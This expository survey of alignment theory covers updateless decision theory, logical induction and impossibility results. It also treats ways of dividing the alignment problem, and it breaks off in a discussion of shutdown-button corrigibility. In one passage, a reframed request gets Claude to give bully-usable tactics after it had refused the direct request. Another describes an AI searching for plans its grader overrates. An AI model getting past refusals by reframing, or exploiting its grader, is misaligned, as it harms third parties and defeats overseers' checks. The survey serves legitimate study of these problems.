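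The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, which earns $5 half the time and $110 the other half, or $57.50 on average. An agent that knows the bit gets $10 every time. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus to win, so it takes the $10. When the bit is 1, it would like to have been an agent that takes the $5 on 0, but it is too late to change that, so it takes the $10 without the bonus.

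Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even though refusing is socially awkward, so that a refusal won't give them away when they do have one. Poker players hide whether their hands are good or bad in much the same way.

An updateless agent with an ordinary prior would go back to its beliefs from before it saw the bit and choose the policy that was best according to them. A logical inductor has no suitable beliefs to go back to. The criterion constrains its prices only in the long run, so the early ones can be almost arbitrary and are a poor basis for choosing a policy. Its later prices are much better, but by then it may have worked out the fact it needed to be uncertain about. In a mugging that uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent would need sensible beliefs about everything relevant while still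 being uncertain about the digit.

Demski and colleagues also describe a problem of size. An agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even when it sees nothing new, so its policy has to specify what to do in each possible state of belief. To compare policies, the agent needs a probability for each of these states. But on any day a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of those probabilities is far longer than any of those sentences, so it has no probability that day.

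So each partial solution relies on something the other doesn't supply. The updateless rule depends entirely on the agent's earliest beliefs, but logical induction guarantees only that beliefs will eventually be good.

### Attempts to supply one

Garrabrant's own attempt, introduced in *Universal Inductors*, was the universal inductor, a logical inductor that is given no theorems and has proper probabilities at every stage. It takes in a theorem only by conditioning on it, as an ordinary reasoner does with an observation, so the agent can undo the step and return to its earlier probabilities.

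A universal inductor's uncertainty is about which axioms hold, but the mugging requires the agent to be unsure of the result of a calculation. A short program can produce the digits of pi, and the inductor gives simple patterns a high probability. Once it has run for long enough and been given enough of the early digits, it will give the correct value of a distant digit a probability close to 1, even if the agent has forgotten the axioms of arithmetic or never accepted them.

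*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a more favourable interpretation, in which the agent is right to use what it knows. If the digit brings the reward, the agent loses nothing by promising to pay in the other case. If the digit brings the bill, the agent refuses. The predictor then has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different, and it's unclear what this means. The traders calculate pi in countless ways, some of them disguised, and a predictor that changed one digit consistently would have to change the rest of mathematics too. If it changed only the calculations it recognised, it might pay one agent and not another because they calculate differently. Demski and colleagues had to rule out this sort of unfairness for their theorem, so the condition itself may be faulty.

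Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes a more practical route. The agent runs an inductor briefly and uses those rough beliefs to choose a policy, which determines how it uses the results of a longer run. This handles several of the standard problems, although Demski didn't think it gave much of the insight a real solution would. It is also unclear how brief the first run should be. If it's too short, the agent chooses a bad policy, and if it's too long, the agent has already learned the digit. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski asked whether solving the problem of untaken actions would solve this one as well, and found a plausible substitute for updatelessness. But the substitute requires a trustworthy account of what would have followed if a program had given a different output, and no such account exists.

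*UDT1.01* goes back to the early prices. These are hard to consult later because each price in a logical inductor can depend on all the others, so nobody can work out what the day-10 price would have been for a sentence the market hadn't priced. *UDT1.01* arranges sentences by length and lets each price depend only on sentences that are no longer, on the same day or earlier. A program can then calculate the day-10 price of any sentence, however long. One version gives the agent thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. Such an agent pays the mugger when the bet is on the trillionth digit of pi, which it can't work out in that time, but refuses when the bet is on whether 206,892,346 is even. Technical obstacles remain. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the full algorithm in the eighth, but the index of the series lists five.

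Eisenstat's proposal, which Demski and colleagues published in 2025, assigns probabilities to sentences too long for the market to have priced, such as "tomorrow's price list will be this one". These probabilities always make today's price the average of tomorrow's possible prices. If a sentence costs 40 cents today and could cost 30 or 60 tomorrow, those outcomes must have probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. Each day's change in prices then becomes an ordinary update on an observation, which the updateless rule can handle.

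This deals with the size problem but not with the poor quality of early beliefs. Even a market that is certain its prices will never change can satisfy the requirement, which is clearly not the intent. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would let the updateless rule work, but they have no proof. *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes Demski's 2025 follow-up paper as an incremental improvement.

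### Learning against updatelessness

In 2023 Martín Soto and Demski added conditions to logical induction so that they could at least state an updateless rule for it. Demski and colleagues later wrote that the resulting version was "not a very good one". It led to no theorem about stability, but it did lead to an argument that learning and updatelessness conflict.

An agent that works out a digit of pi can use it wherever the digit matters, but it can no longer act as if the digit might have been different, so it does badly in the mugging. The agent faces the same trade-off with every other fact it might learn. If it knew exactly what lay ahead, it could have both benefits, for example by planning to use the digit in a quiz and ignore it when the mugger turns up. But agents rarely know which situations they will face, or which facts will matter in them.

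Soto and Demski argue that an agent cannot avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use, because that decision is itself a choice that others can predict. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the agent has updated after all. If it doesn't, the agent is following a plan it made in ignorance, which may be a bad one.

Defenders of updatelessness rightly object that an updateless agent never has to avoid learning, because it can respond to any fact as its earlier self would have wanted. But the earlier self still has to judge which responses to allow, and agents with different priors will judge differently. The trade-off is about which facts an agent's actions should depend on, and no rule settles that for every agent.

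A variant of counterfactual mugging in *Understanding Trust* shows why. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the predictor tosses it a few times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. One kind of predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing this same demonstration, so the agent should use it to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11, the point where losing $100 and gaining $1,000 balance. Another kind averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, so the agent should ignore the one it saw and pay. An agent that always updates on the demonstration does worse against the second predictor, and one that never updates loses money to the first. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reaches a similar rule, that an agent should learn whatever the predictor will hold fixed and only then choose its policy.

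When two agents try to be updateless about each other, they can end up in a commitment race. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who waits to see what the other does will swerve if the other is determined enough to go straight, so each would rather commit to driving straight before learning anything about the other. Even thinking about what the other is likely to do can be a disadvantage, since it may give a driver a reason to swerve. If both reason this way, they both commit before they know much, and they crash.

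### Worst cases instead of a prior

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Diffractor, avoids some of these difficulties by representing an agent's beliefs as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each policy by how well it does under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that the theory "basically solves" Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar puzzles.

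Much of this comes from how the agent updates. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent keeps a record of what its policy would have earned there. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying loses $100 if a fair coin lands heads and gains $1,000 if it lands tails, so it is worth $450 on average. After the coin lands heads, the agent still counts the $500 that tails contributed to that average, so it still values the policy at $450 and pays.

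Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agents of this kind. They tested one on a small Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to doing so at that point. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. In another experiment, the agent had to learn which of two levers paid out more often, while allowing for the possibility that the better one was a trap, but nothing was predicting its choices. In worlds that were nearly all safe, it fell a median of 39.6 points short of the best possible result, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary agent with an accurate prior.

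These results are encouraging, but they leave the original difficulty largely unresolved. The agents handle prediction in one experiment and learning in another, and neither experiment involves uncertainty about the result of a long calculation. The problems are also very small, and no state carries over from one step to the next.

### Missed overlap or empty overlap

Some researchers think a joint theory may still exist. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in an agent's probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. In the essay *Coherent Care*, Demski still defends updatelessness but accepts that it has a real drawback, because somebody has to supply the prior and decide which mathematical truths it should contain.

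A more modest proposal is to update on computations but not on observations. An agent that does this pays when the mugger uses a coin and refuses when the mugger uses a digit of pi. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, which should make commitment races less severe, and muggings over digits of pi are presumably rare. Critics reply that bargaining between agents that can reason about each other has the same structure as those muggings and may be common, and that a rival might not respect the distinction between computations and observations. It's also not obvious where to draw the line, since reading an answer off a calculator is an observation that reveals the result of a computation.

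Others would give up updatelessness. According to *Coherent Care*, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds that updateless theories address which policy is best, while ordinary theories address which action is best now. Demski replies that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) keeps part of what updateless theories were meant to achieve. Its agents treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do, which can support cooperation without an account of what would follow if a calculation had come out differently. But this is a form of evidential decision theory, so by itself it gives no reason to pay the mugger.

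Whether the overlap is empty probably depends on how much we require of the agent. The example of the two predictors and the biased coin shows that an agent can't follow one fixed rule about what to update on and also do as well as possible against every predictor. An updateless agent with a good prior avoids this problem because it can take into account which predictor it is likely to be facing. It is still an open question whether an agent with limited computing power could have a prior good enough for this, and the trade-off argument doesn't rule it out.

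Researchers have not found a joint solution in years of trying, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. *UDT1.01* attributes the slow progress to researchers trying to cover every possible environment, including ones that reward a single arbitrary policy and punish all the others. No method can learn to do well in all of those environments, so the failure to find one is little reason to doubt that a solution exists for a narrower class.

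The partial solutions have at least made the problem much clearer. When theorists assumed that agents knew all of mathematics, a mugging over a digit of pi could hardly arise, because the agent would never have been uncertain about the digit. Logical induction gave them an agent that starts out uncertain and then learns, and within months Garrabrant could say precisely where the updateless rule broke down. Universal inductors failed, but they showed that being unsure of the axioms is different from being unsure of a calculation, and any attempt at a joint theory now has to account for that difference.

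## Conditions that cannot all be met

Nobody knows yet whether updateless choice and logical uncertainty have a joint solution. Researchers have proved that some other lists of conditions have none, as with Selmer's cubic. Such a proof covers only the conditions as written, so the next step is usually to decide which to weaken.

### Certainty from examples

Gaifman inductivity, one of the 17 conditions for reasoning under logical uncertainty, requires belief in a true general claim to approach certainty as more of its instances are confirmed. At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that this requirement has an unwelcome consequence.

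Their theorem is about two kinds of sentence. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every number *x*, …", where a program can check the rest for any particular *x*. An example is "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". One counterexample would refute it, but no number of examples would prove it. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that …", as in "for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2". A program can't recognise a counterexample to this sentence, because it might still find a larger pair if it kept searching.

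MIRI's *New report* announced a result by Sawin and Demski about programs that keep revising their probabilities, where each probability eventually settles. According to the report, if the probability of every true Π1 sentence approaches 1 and the probabilities also have some plausible coherence properties, then some short, true Π2 sentences must end up with arbitrarily low probabilities.

One way to see why is to use a sentence about its own probability, which logicians can write in arithmetic. Let S be the sentence "for every day, there is a later day on which the program gives S less than 1%". S is a Π2 sentence because anyone can run the program to check what probability it gives S on a given day.

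Suppose S is false. Then from some day on, say day 500, the program always gives S a probability of at least 1%. "From day 500 on, S never falls below 1%" is therefore a true Π1 sentence, so its probability approaches 1. But it implies that S is false, so the probability of S must approach 0 and fall below 1%, which is a contradiction. S is therefore true, which means that the program gives S less than 1% on infinitely many days and the probability can't settle above 1%. The same argument works with one in a billion instead of 1%.

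Garrabrant and colleagues report that a program cannot satisfy Gaifman inductivity if it is even very weakly coherent and also avoids lasting certainty without proof. Gaifman inductivity is impossible for any program that is fully coherent in the limit, even one that allows such certainty, so logical induction does not include it.

Giving up the formal condition probably matters less than it seems to. If the axioms don't settle whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a logical inductor's probability for the claim will not converge to 1, however many examples it processes. But if the claim is true, each example is a theorem that follows a simple pattern, so the inductor will eventually assign a high probability to each new example before anyone checks it. This would satisfy most people who want a reasoner to generalise well, though it doesn't meet the formal condition.

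Any two of the three conditions can hold together. Logical inductors have coherent final probabilities that a program can approach. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) constructs coherent probabilities that satisfy Gaifman inductivity, but no program can approach them. A program could give every Π1 sentence probability 1 until it finds a counterexample, and give every other sentence probability 1/2. These probabilities satisfy Gaifman inductivity but are far from coherent.

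### Proofs in a misleading order

Demski's post *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, from around May 2016, proves another conflict. A troll here is someone who shows a reasoner only correct proofs but chooses which ones to show and in what order. Demski showed that for a large class of reasoners, a troll can push the reasoner's belief in an unsettled sentence up or down as far and as often as the troll likes.

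The simplest version, which is mainly Garrabrant's, makes four assumptions:

- A program can calculate the reasoner's probabilities.
- The probabilities respect the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- No theorem has a probability of zero.
- The reasoner learns a theorem by a Bayesian update, which means ruling out the possibilities where the theorem is false and rescaling the rest.

Suppose the reasoner gives a sentence A a probability of 80%. The troll finds a theorem B that the reasoner would think at most 50% likely if A were true. Then the troll proves "A implies B", which is a theorem because B is. Updating on this proof rules out the cases where A is true and B is false, which make up at least half of A's 80%. That leaves at most 40 percentage points for A, compared with 20 for its negation, so A falls to 67% or less. A second such proof brings it to 50% or less, and after ten proofs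 in total it is below 0.4%. To raise A's probability instead, the troll finds a theorem C that seems unlikely if A is false, and proves "if A is false, then C".

The troll can always find a suitable B. Otherwise, assuming A is true, the reasoner would give every theorem a probability above 50% and every refutable sentence a probability below 50%. A program could then use these probabilities to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

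Something similar happens to people. The Banach–Tarski theorem shows that the axiom of choice, a standard assumption in set theory, allows someone to cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. Demski suggests that learning this may make a person doubt the axiom. This seems reasonable, but a person who heard only about the axiom's strange consequences would probably doubt it too much.

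Demski worried more that reasoners might troll themselves than that someone else would troll them, because the order in which they happen to look for proofs could mislead them. The problem also affects sentences that somebody will later prove or refute, so the reasoner can be badly wrong about questions that have answers.

Logical inductors avoid the problem, because their prices converge no matter what order the theorems arrive in. But they don't learn theorems by updating a fixed prior. Demski wanted a reasoner that did, arguing that an agent that changed its mathematical beliefs in some other way would want to rewrite itself. Demski also proved that updating on "B is provable" instead of on B doesn't help.

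### The untrollable mathematician

In January 2018 Demski published a solution by Sam Eisenstat in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat's reasoner assumes that Nature announces sentences one at a time, choosing each at random, with every sentence having a nonzero chance of being chosen. Nature skips any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by basic logic. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the chance that Nature eventually announces it. This method is a version of the Demski prior from 2012.

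The new part is that when someone proves "A implies B", the reasoner updates on the fact that this sentence was the next announcement, not on the sentence being true or provable. Otherwise, the reasoner fits the assumptions of the earlier theorem: a program can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy, they respect basic logic, and it uses ordinary Bayesian updates.

Suppose A has a one-in-a-million chance in each draw. Until the announcements settle A, it could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability can't fall below one in a million. The chance that "not A" comes next sets an upper limit in the same way. These limits hold even though the reasoner is wrong about where the proofs come from, since a troll doesn't draw sentences at random. The probabilities also converge, and their final values depend only on which sentences Nature eventually announces, not on the order. This convergence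 is a stronger protection than the limits, which still let a troll move A's probability across a wide range.

Someone at MIRI suggested in 2016 that the trouble came from ignoring the source of the information. A person shown a series of red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether the balls were picked at random or on purpose. Demski liked the idea but couldn't find a good way to model it. Eisenstat's reasoner does include a source, though a very crude one.

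The new prior seems to keep only some of the strengths of logical inductors. If Nature eventually announces every theorem, the final probabilities are fully coherent. But Eisenstat's guarantees don't cover how good the probabilities are before the relevant proofs arrive, which is what the Benford test was meant to measure. The lottery treats most sentences as nearly unrelated, so the first digits of a thousand powers of 3 probably do little to help the reasoner predict the first digit of the next.

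The lottery also generally assigns probability zero to a theory with infinitely many independent axioms, because infinitely many draws would have to agree with it. Logical inductors don't have this problem if a program can list the axioms. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up from February 2018, replaces the draws of individual sentences with draws of programs that list sentences. This makes the probabilities harder to calculate, since a program may take arbitrarily long to settle a particular sentence. The construction needs extra steps to prevent this.

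### Advice that everyone can read

An AI assistant should help people with good intentions without being useful to people with bad ones, but often it can't tell them apart. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues give an example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. But when the user claimed to be the victim and asked what strategies the coworker might use, it provided a list that a bully could use just as well.

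Mattsson and colleagues study whether a cleverer assistant could find advice that helps only victims. They use a game between a defender and an attacker in which whatever one gains, the other loses. Each chooses a strategy, which may include choosing at random between options. Both know the payoffs, but the best strategy may be too hard for them to work out. The AI can work it out, and it gives advice that both can read.

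In one game, a defender divides guards of different strengths between two gates. The attacker, whose strength is half the guards' total, picks a gate, and the stronger side wins. A coin toss decides a tie at the north gate, and the defender wins a tie at the south gate. If the guards can be divided into two equally strong groups, the attacker should choose the north gate two-thirds of the time, and otherwise half the time. Guards of strengths 2, 3 and 5 can be divided equally, while guards of strengths 1, 2 and 5 can't. With hundreds of guards, it can be extremely hard to work out whether an equal division exists. But the defender's best strategy includes an equal division whenever there is one, so anyone who sees that strategy learns how to attack.

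The main theorem covers nearly all games in which the payoffs fit in a table. It assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. Three conditions then conflict:

- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the advice lets the defender work out their best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the attacker still can't work out theirs.
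- **No situational awareness:** both players get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

If the defender can work out their best strategy from the advice, the attacker can work out that strategy too. It shows which of the defender's options matter and which attacks do equally well against it, so in every game the attacker can then find their own best strategy by solving linear equations.

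Mattsson and colleagues also show that any two of the conditions can be met together, provided the attacker needs help. The AI can meet two by telling only the defender, telling everyone, or saying nothing.

The theorem is proved, but its conditions differ from the informal ones in important ways. Maximal helpfulness requires a perfect strategy in every game, which nobody expects from an assistant. When Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude for an answer that would help only a sincere person, it suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague. The advice is imperfect but seems more useful to a victim than to a bully, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem also doesn't determine how much helpfulness an assistant must give up to do less harm.

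The harm condition is a worse match. In this type of game, the defender's best strategy guarantees a certain payoff however well the attacker plays. If the attacker reads the advice, a defender who follows it therefore loses only what they might have gained from the attacker's mistakes. The model leaves out people like the coworker, who are in much more danger because they may never have asked for advice.

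The main theorem's computing assumption is also odd. An ordinary laptop can find the best strategies in a table with thousands of options, so a real attacker would hardly need the AI's help. The theorem depends on a finer distinction between problems that many processors can solve very quickly together and problems that they probably can't. The game with the guards is more realistic in this respect, because no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

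The conflict is less general when the players lack information rather than computing power. If a treasure is in one of two places and only the AI knows where, telling the defender privately raises their average share from 1/2 to 3/4, while telling both players leaves it at 1/2. But in another game, the AI can raise the defender's average payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 by publishing some facts and withholding others, although publishing everything wouldn't raise it.

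An AI that tries to help a defender can leave it worse off. Suppose the AI can deter attackers by publishing proof that the defender is strong. Attackers will then take its silence to mean that the defender is weak. In one example, this reduces the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. The defender would be better off if the AI could commit to silence in advance.

### The RLHF trilemma

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train AI assistants. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers the reward model scores highly. In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that no version of RLHF can represent diverse human values, be practical to compute, and be robust to attacks and changed circumstances at the same time.

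The paper gives an example in which annotators in San Francisco find a direct answer helpful and annotators in Tokyo find it rude. Collecting both views makes the reward model's data less consistent. If the developer then makes training more conservative to compensate, the system drifts back to the majority view. The example is plausible, and the paper defines each of the three properties mathematically. It claims to prove that they conflict but contains no proof. Its central claim appears as an "informal trilemma statement", and its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches".

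The definitions don't fit the argument very well either. The paper counts a system as representative if the reward model's estimate of how much people value it is close to the true average. A system that 90% of people like and 10% hate can meet this condition perfectly, so the condition doesn't protect minorities. It also doesn't obviously require a huge sample. If people give scores between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 10,000 people is enough to estimate the average for one system to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, even for the world's population, whereas Sahoo and colleagues put the requirement at 10 to 100 million samples. The annotators' similar backgrounds, which the paper also criticises, may be a bigger problem than their number.

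Robustness has a similar mismatch. It is defined by how a system performs under a random disturbance, but the argument that it requires a lot of computation involves finding the worst possible disturbance, which is usually much harder. Meeting all the requirements would take an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10⁵¹ operations. One modern AI chip could perform the low end of that range in roughly ten seconds, while the high end is far beyond the capacity of all the computers on Earth.

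Sahoo and colleagues recommend that developers decide openly which condition to relax. A developer might represent about 30 core values, or test against 100 realistic threats instead of every possible one. These choices may be sensible anyway, but the trilemma doesn't yet show that anyone has to make them. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that developers could use the trilemma as an excuse for biased systems, and they think current systems could improve a great deal before reaching any theoretical limit.

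### Choosing what to give up

Partial solutions make an impossibility proof easier to interpret. If nobody had met one of the conditions, that condition might be impossible by itself, and relaxing the others would be pointless. Once each condition has been met separately, researchers know that the conflict comes from the combination. Examples that meet all but one of the conditions are even more useful, because they show that dropping the remaining one is enough to resolve the conflict.

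For this purpose, a partial solution doesn't have to be good. An AI that says nothing shows that advice can be public without helping attackers, and inventing it took no research. The need for such examples is therefore a weak reason to spend years on a subproblem. The Demski prior was much more valuable because Eisenstat reused it six years later to solve a problem that nobody had stated when Demski published the prior.

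A proof that conditions conflict shows that something has to change, but usually not what. Mattsson and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the conflict in their theorem. A company could screen its users, or the AI could ask questions that a real victim would find easier to answer, though attackers may learn to imitate victims. The AI could also give everyone less precise advice, which would make it less useful to honest users. The best option depends on how much each condition matters to the people involved.

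It can help to look at the step where a proof uses each assumption. The troll's method works because the reasoner responds to "A implies B" only by ruling out the cases where A is true and B is false. Eisenstat changed that step and left the rest of the reasoner largely unchanged.

Dropping a condition achieves nothing if the remaining ones imply it. Mercier and colleagues found this in a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add up. It also includes a strong form of Gaifman inductivity, which covers general claims of any complexity. No formula of arithmetic can define probabilities that satisfy all these conditions, so no program can compute them.

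Gaifman inductivity, which seems the obvious condition to drop, cannot be dropped on its own, because the other two conditions imply it under the framework's assumption that general claims can only be about the ordinary whole numbers. Mercier and colleagues therefore had to rewrite those two conditions as well, requiring certainty only about what the axioms can prove. Computable probabilities would need still weaker conditions.

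## Ways of dividing the alignment problem

Proving that a set of conditions has no joint solution requires first listing the conditions. Alignment researchers have written several such lists, and some researchers think the best-known one made the problem harder.

### Outer alignment, inner alignment and objective robustness

Suppose a hospital trains a robot to deliver medicine. A program scores the robot's behaviour, and the training algorithm adjusts the robot's network to raise the score.

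The score might reward the wrong thing, perhaps by counting deliveries to the wrong patient. That is a failure of outer alignment.

Even with a good score, the robot might learn the wrong lesson. If every patient in training wore a green wristband, it might learn to bring medicine to anyone in green. In a hospital where visitors wear green badges, it would then deliver medicine to visitors, still quickly and without spills. Researchers call this a failure of objective robustness. It is also a failure of inner alignment if the robot has an internal goal of bringing medicine to people in green and plans how to achieve it. Objective robustness is the broader idea because a robot that runs on habit may make the same mistake without having such a goal.

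The robot might also aim at the right thing and get stuck in an unfamiliar lift, which is a failure of capability robustness.

Demski's 2021 map arranges these ideas in an and-or graph. Each arc joins a set of subgoals that are together sufficient for a goal, and where a goal has two arcs, achieving either set is enough. The map has two routes to behavioural alignment, the goal that the system actually behaves as people want.

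| Route | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Through goals | Outer alignment and inner alignment give intent alignment | Intent alignment and inner robustness give behavioural alignment |
| Through generalisation | Objective robustness and capability robustness give robustness | Robustness and alignment in training give behavioural alignment |

On the route through goals, the robot's internal goal matches the score, and the score matches what people want. The internal goal therefore matches what people want, which is called intent alignment. Inner robustness means the robot also pursues that goal competently in unfamiliar places.

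The route through generalisation doesn't require an internal goal. A robust robot earns high scores in a wide range of situations, so if high scores went with good behaviour in training, good behaviour should continue. But the score can shape the robot only through situations that come up in training, and objective robustness requires the robot to score well in other situations too. Demski later proposed a weaker version, in which the robot only has to generalise "acceptably", without doing anything terrible.

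### A gap between the two routes

A reader of the map asked why no arc joined intent alignment to robustness. It might seem enough for one team to achieve intent alignment and another to achieve robustness.

Demski replied that this doesn't quite follow. A system could have a goal that people approve of but be very bad at achieving it and very good at something else. The robot's goal might be for patients to recover, but it might lack most of the knowledge needed to help them, while its habits reliably raise a score that counts deliveries to the wrong patient. Both teams would have succeeded, but patients would still get the wrong medicine.

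Intent alignment has to be paired with competence at pursuing the system's internal goal, but robustness supplies competence at achieving the score. Robustness has to be paired with a score that fits what people want, at least in training, and intent alignment doesn't guarantee one, because a bad score can happen to produce a good goal. Adding either missing piece would complete one of the routes. Demski expected developers with both intent alignment and robustness to be well placed anyway. This seems right, since a system skilled at everything except pursuing its own goal would be odd, so the missing pieces may matter little in practice.

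Whether two results fit together can also depend on definitions. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), Demski lists the definitions of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose diagram was the starting point for the map. Hubinger defined intent alignment by the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve, and intent alignment in that sense must be combined with capability robustness to give alignment. Demski preferred to define it by the system's internal goal, in which case it must be combined with inner robustness instead.

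One commenter supported the change because tests often fit several goals. The robot's training fits both "reach patients" and "reach people in green". If the robot then misses patients in a new hospital, a tester who assumed the first goal would record a loss of skill, even though the robot had never been trying to reach patients. Another commenter objected that even people may not have the tidy internal goals that Demski's definition requires.

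### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the goal-based approach altogether. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) disputes each step of a strict version in which developers find a score that captures what people want, train the AI on that score, and get the AI to care about nothing else.

The strict version needs a score that stays accurate however hard a clever AI tries to raise it. Suppose a developer wants diamonds and builds an AI whose goal is to maximize a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce, rather than to produce diamonds. The AI will search for plans that the grader overrates, so the developer has to protect the grader from it. Turner is 95% confident that such plans will exist, because there are so many possible plans and real-world grading is never exact.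 Researchers have failed to find a safe score even for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing. Turner suspects that grading itself is the problem, since simple goals have been as hard to grade as complicated ones.

The strict version also assumes that the score has to represent the goal. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats bring the dog closer to standing, even though lifted paws aren't the trainer's final goal. Turner compares a training score to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

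Finally, inner alignment requires the AI to care only about the score. Human brains have reward circuits, but people come to value friends, art and their country, and a soldier who falls on a grenade is not trying to maximise reward. In this sense human values are failures of inner alignment. Turner adds that they are the only human-compatible values that have ever arisen, so insisting on perfect inner alignment rules out the only process known to produce such values. An AI might care about many things and still be safe if it cared enough about people.

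The argument from human values is probably the weakest of these. Turner estimates that it provides about one bit of evidence, which would double the odds of the conclusion. That is modest support given how confident the essay is. Human values are also compatible with themselves almost by definition, so we can learn little from the example about how to give them to a machine.

One commenter agreed that scores work like chisels but thought this made alignment harder, because developers would have even less control over the result. Another argued that Turner's approach also needs a fairly reliable score, because training may change what the AI values if it hides a diamond from the sensors and so earns nothing for it. Turner doubted this, and argues in the essay that scores matter most early on, while the AI's values are still forming.

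A further comment defended using the split as a checklist for finding faults in a proposal, but not as a way to divide the work into two separate projects. A method for inner alignment that must work with every possible score can't take shortcuts suited to the scores people care about. And someone who writes a score without knowing the AI's concepts may use terms that mean something different to the AI.

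Hubinger has conceded part of the objection. In a passage that Turner quotes, Hubinger says "our biggest mistake" was presuming that building an aligned model means finding an aligned objective and then a model that optimises it. Hubinger also accepts a looser reading, in which the score only has to produce the intended goal during training, and Turner objects much less to that reading.

An imagined defender in the essay argues that the split can guide researchers to good ideas even if nobody can literally solve either half, which is close to Demski's point about logical induction. Turner replies that many things can guide people to good ideas, and asks why outer and inner alignment should get special attention. The comparison with logical induction strengthens this reply. Garrabrant's finished algorithm passed the Benford test and was coherent in the limit, so earlier methods with one of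 those properties had something the final method needed. But if Turner is right, a good AI may be neither outer nor inner aligned in the strict sense, and a method for achieving either would achieve something the AI doesn't need.

### Motivation and competence

Some researchers prefer to separate motivation from competence. One subproblem is to build an AI that is trying to do what people want, and the other is to make it good enough at doing so.

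Supporters point out that people often manage the first part. A person can sincerely try to help a friend without being able to write down everything the friend values. Mistakes may also do less damage under this division, because a well-meaning but clumsy AI would more often cause small, fixable problems, while a powerful AI with a slightly wrong definition of human values could cause a catastrophe. If most of the danger comes from bad motivation, researchers also know to work on that half first.

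Critics argue that some failures of competence could be just as urgent as failures of motivation. A well-meaning AI might accidentally damage people's values, for instance by inventing entertainment they can't resist or by persuading them with a bad moral argument. It might also fail to protect them from manipulation by other AIs. Supporters reply that a well-motivated AI would recognise its ignorance and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until it understood more. But deciding which actions are drastic already takes some knowledge of what people value.

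The terms are also much less precise than those of the other split, where researchers can at least write down a score and a system that maximises it. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "trying". If one team announced a solution to the motivation problem, another team might therefore be unable to tell whether it was the one its own work relied on.

### Four subproblems that are not separate

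*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) divides a more theoretical problem. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, but standard theories treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game and affects it only through the controller. A real agent has no clear boundary for its inputs and outputs, is smaller than the world it has to model, can change itself, and consists of parts that could work against each other.

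From these complications they derive four subproblems:

- **Decision theory:** how to compare actions when the agent is part of the world.
- **Embedded world-models:** how to model a world that is larger than the agent.
- **Robust delegation:** how to create a more capable successor that stays faithful.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how to keep an agent's parts from working against the whole.

"Embedded Agency" says that the complications an agent faces as part of its world are "very entangled with each other", and that the subproblems are "not four separate problems". For example, an agent can improve itself because it consists of parts. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's own output ends.

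Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency" provides a useful list of topics, but the list does not guarantee that results from different topics will combine. For example, researchers have had trouble combining logical uncertainty, which the paper puts under world-models, with updateless choice, which it puts under decision theory.

Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, appears under robust delegation. It could almost as easily go under subsystem alignment, since accepting shutdown achieves little if the AI's helpers keep running.

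### Five conditions for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises a utility function, which gives every outcome a number of points, and they want a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
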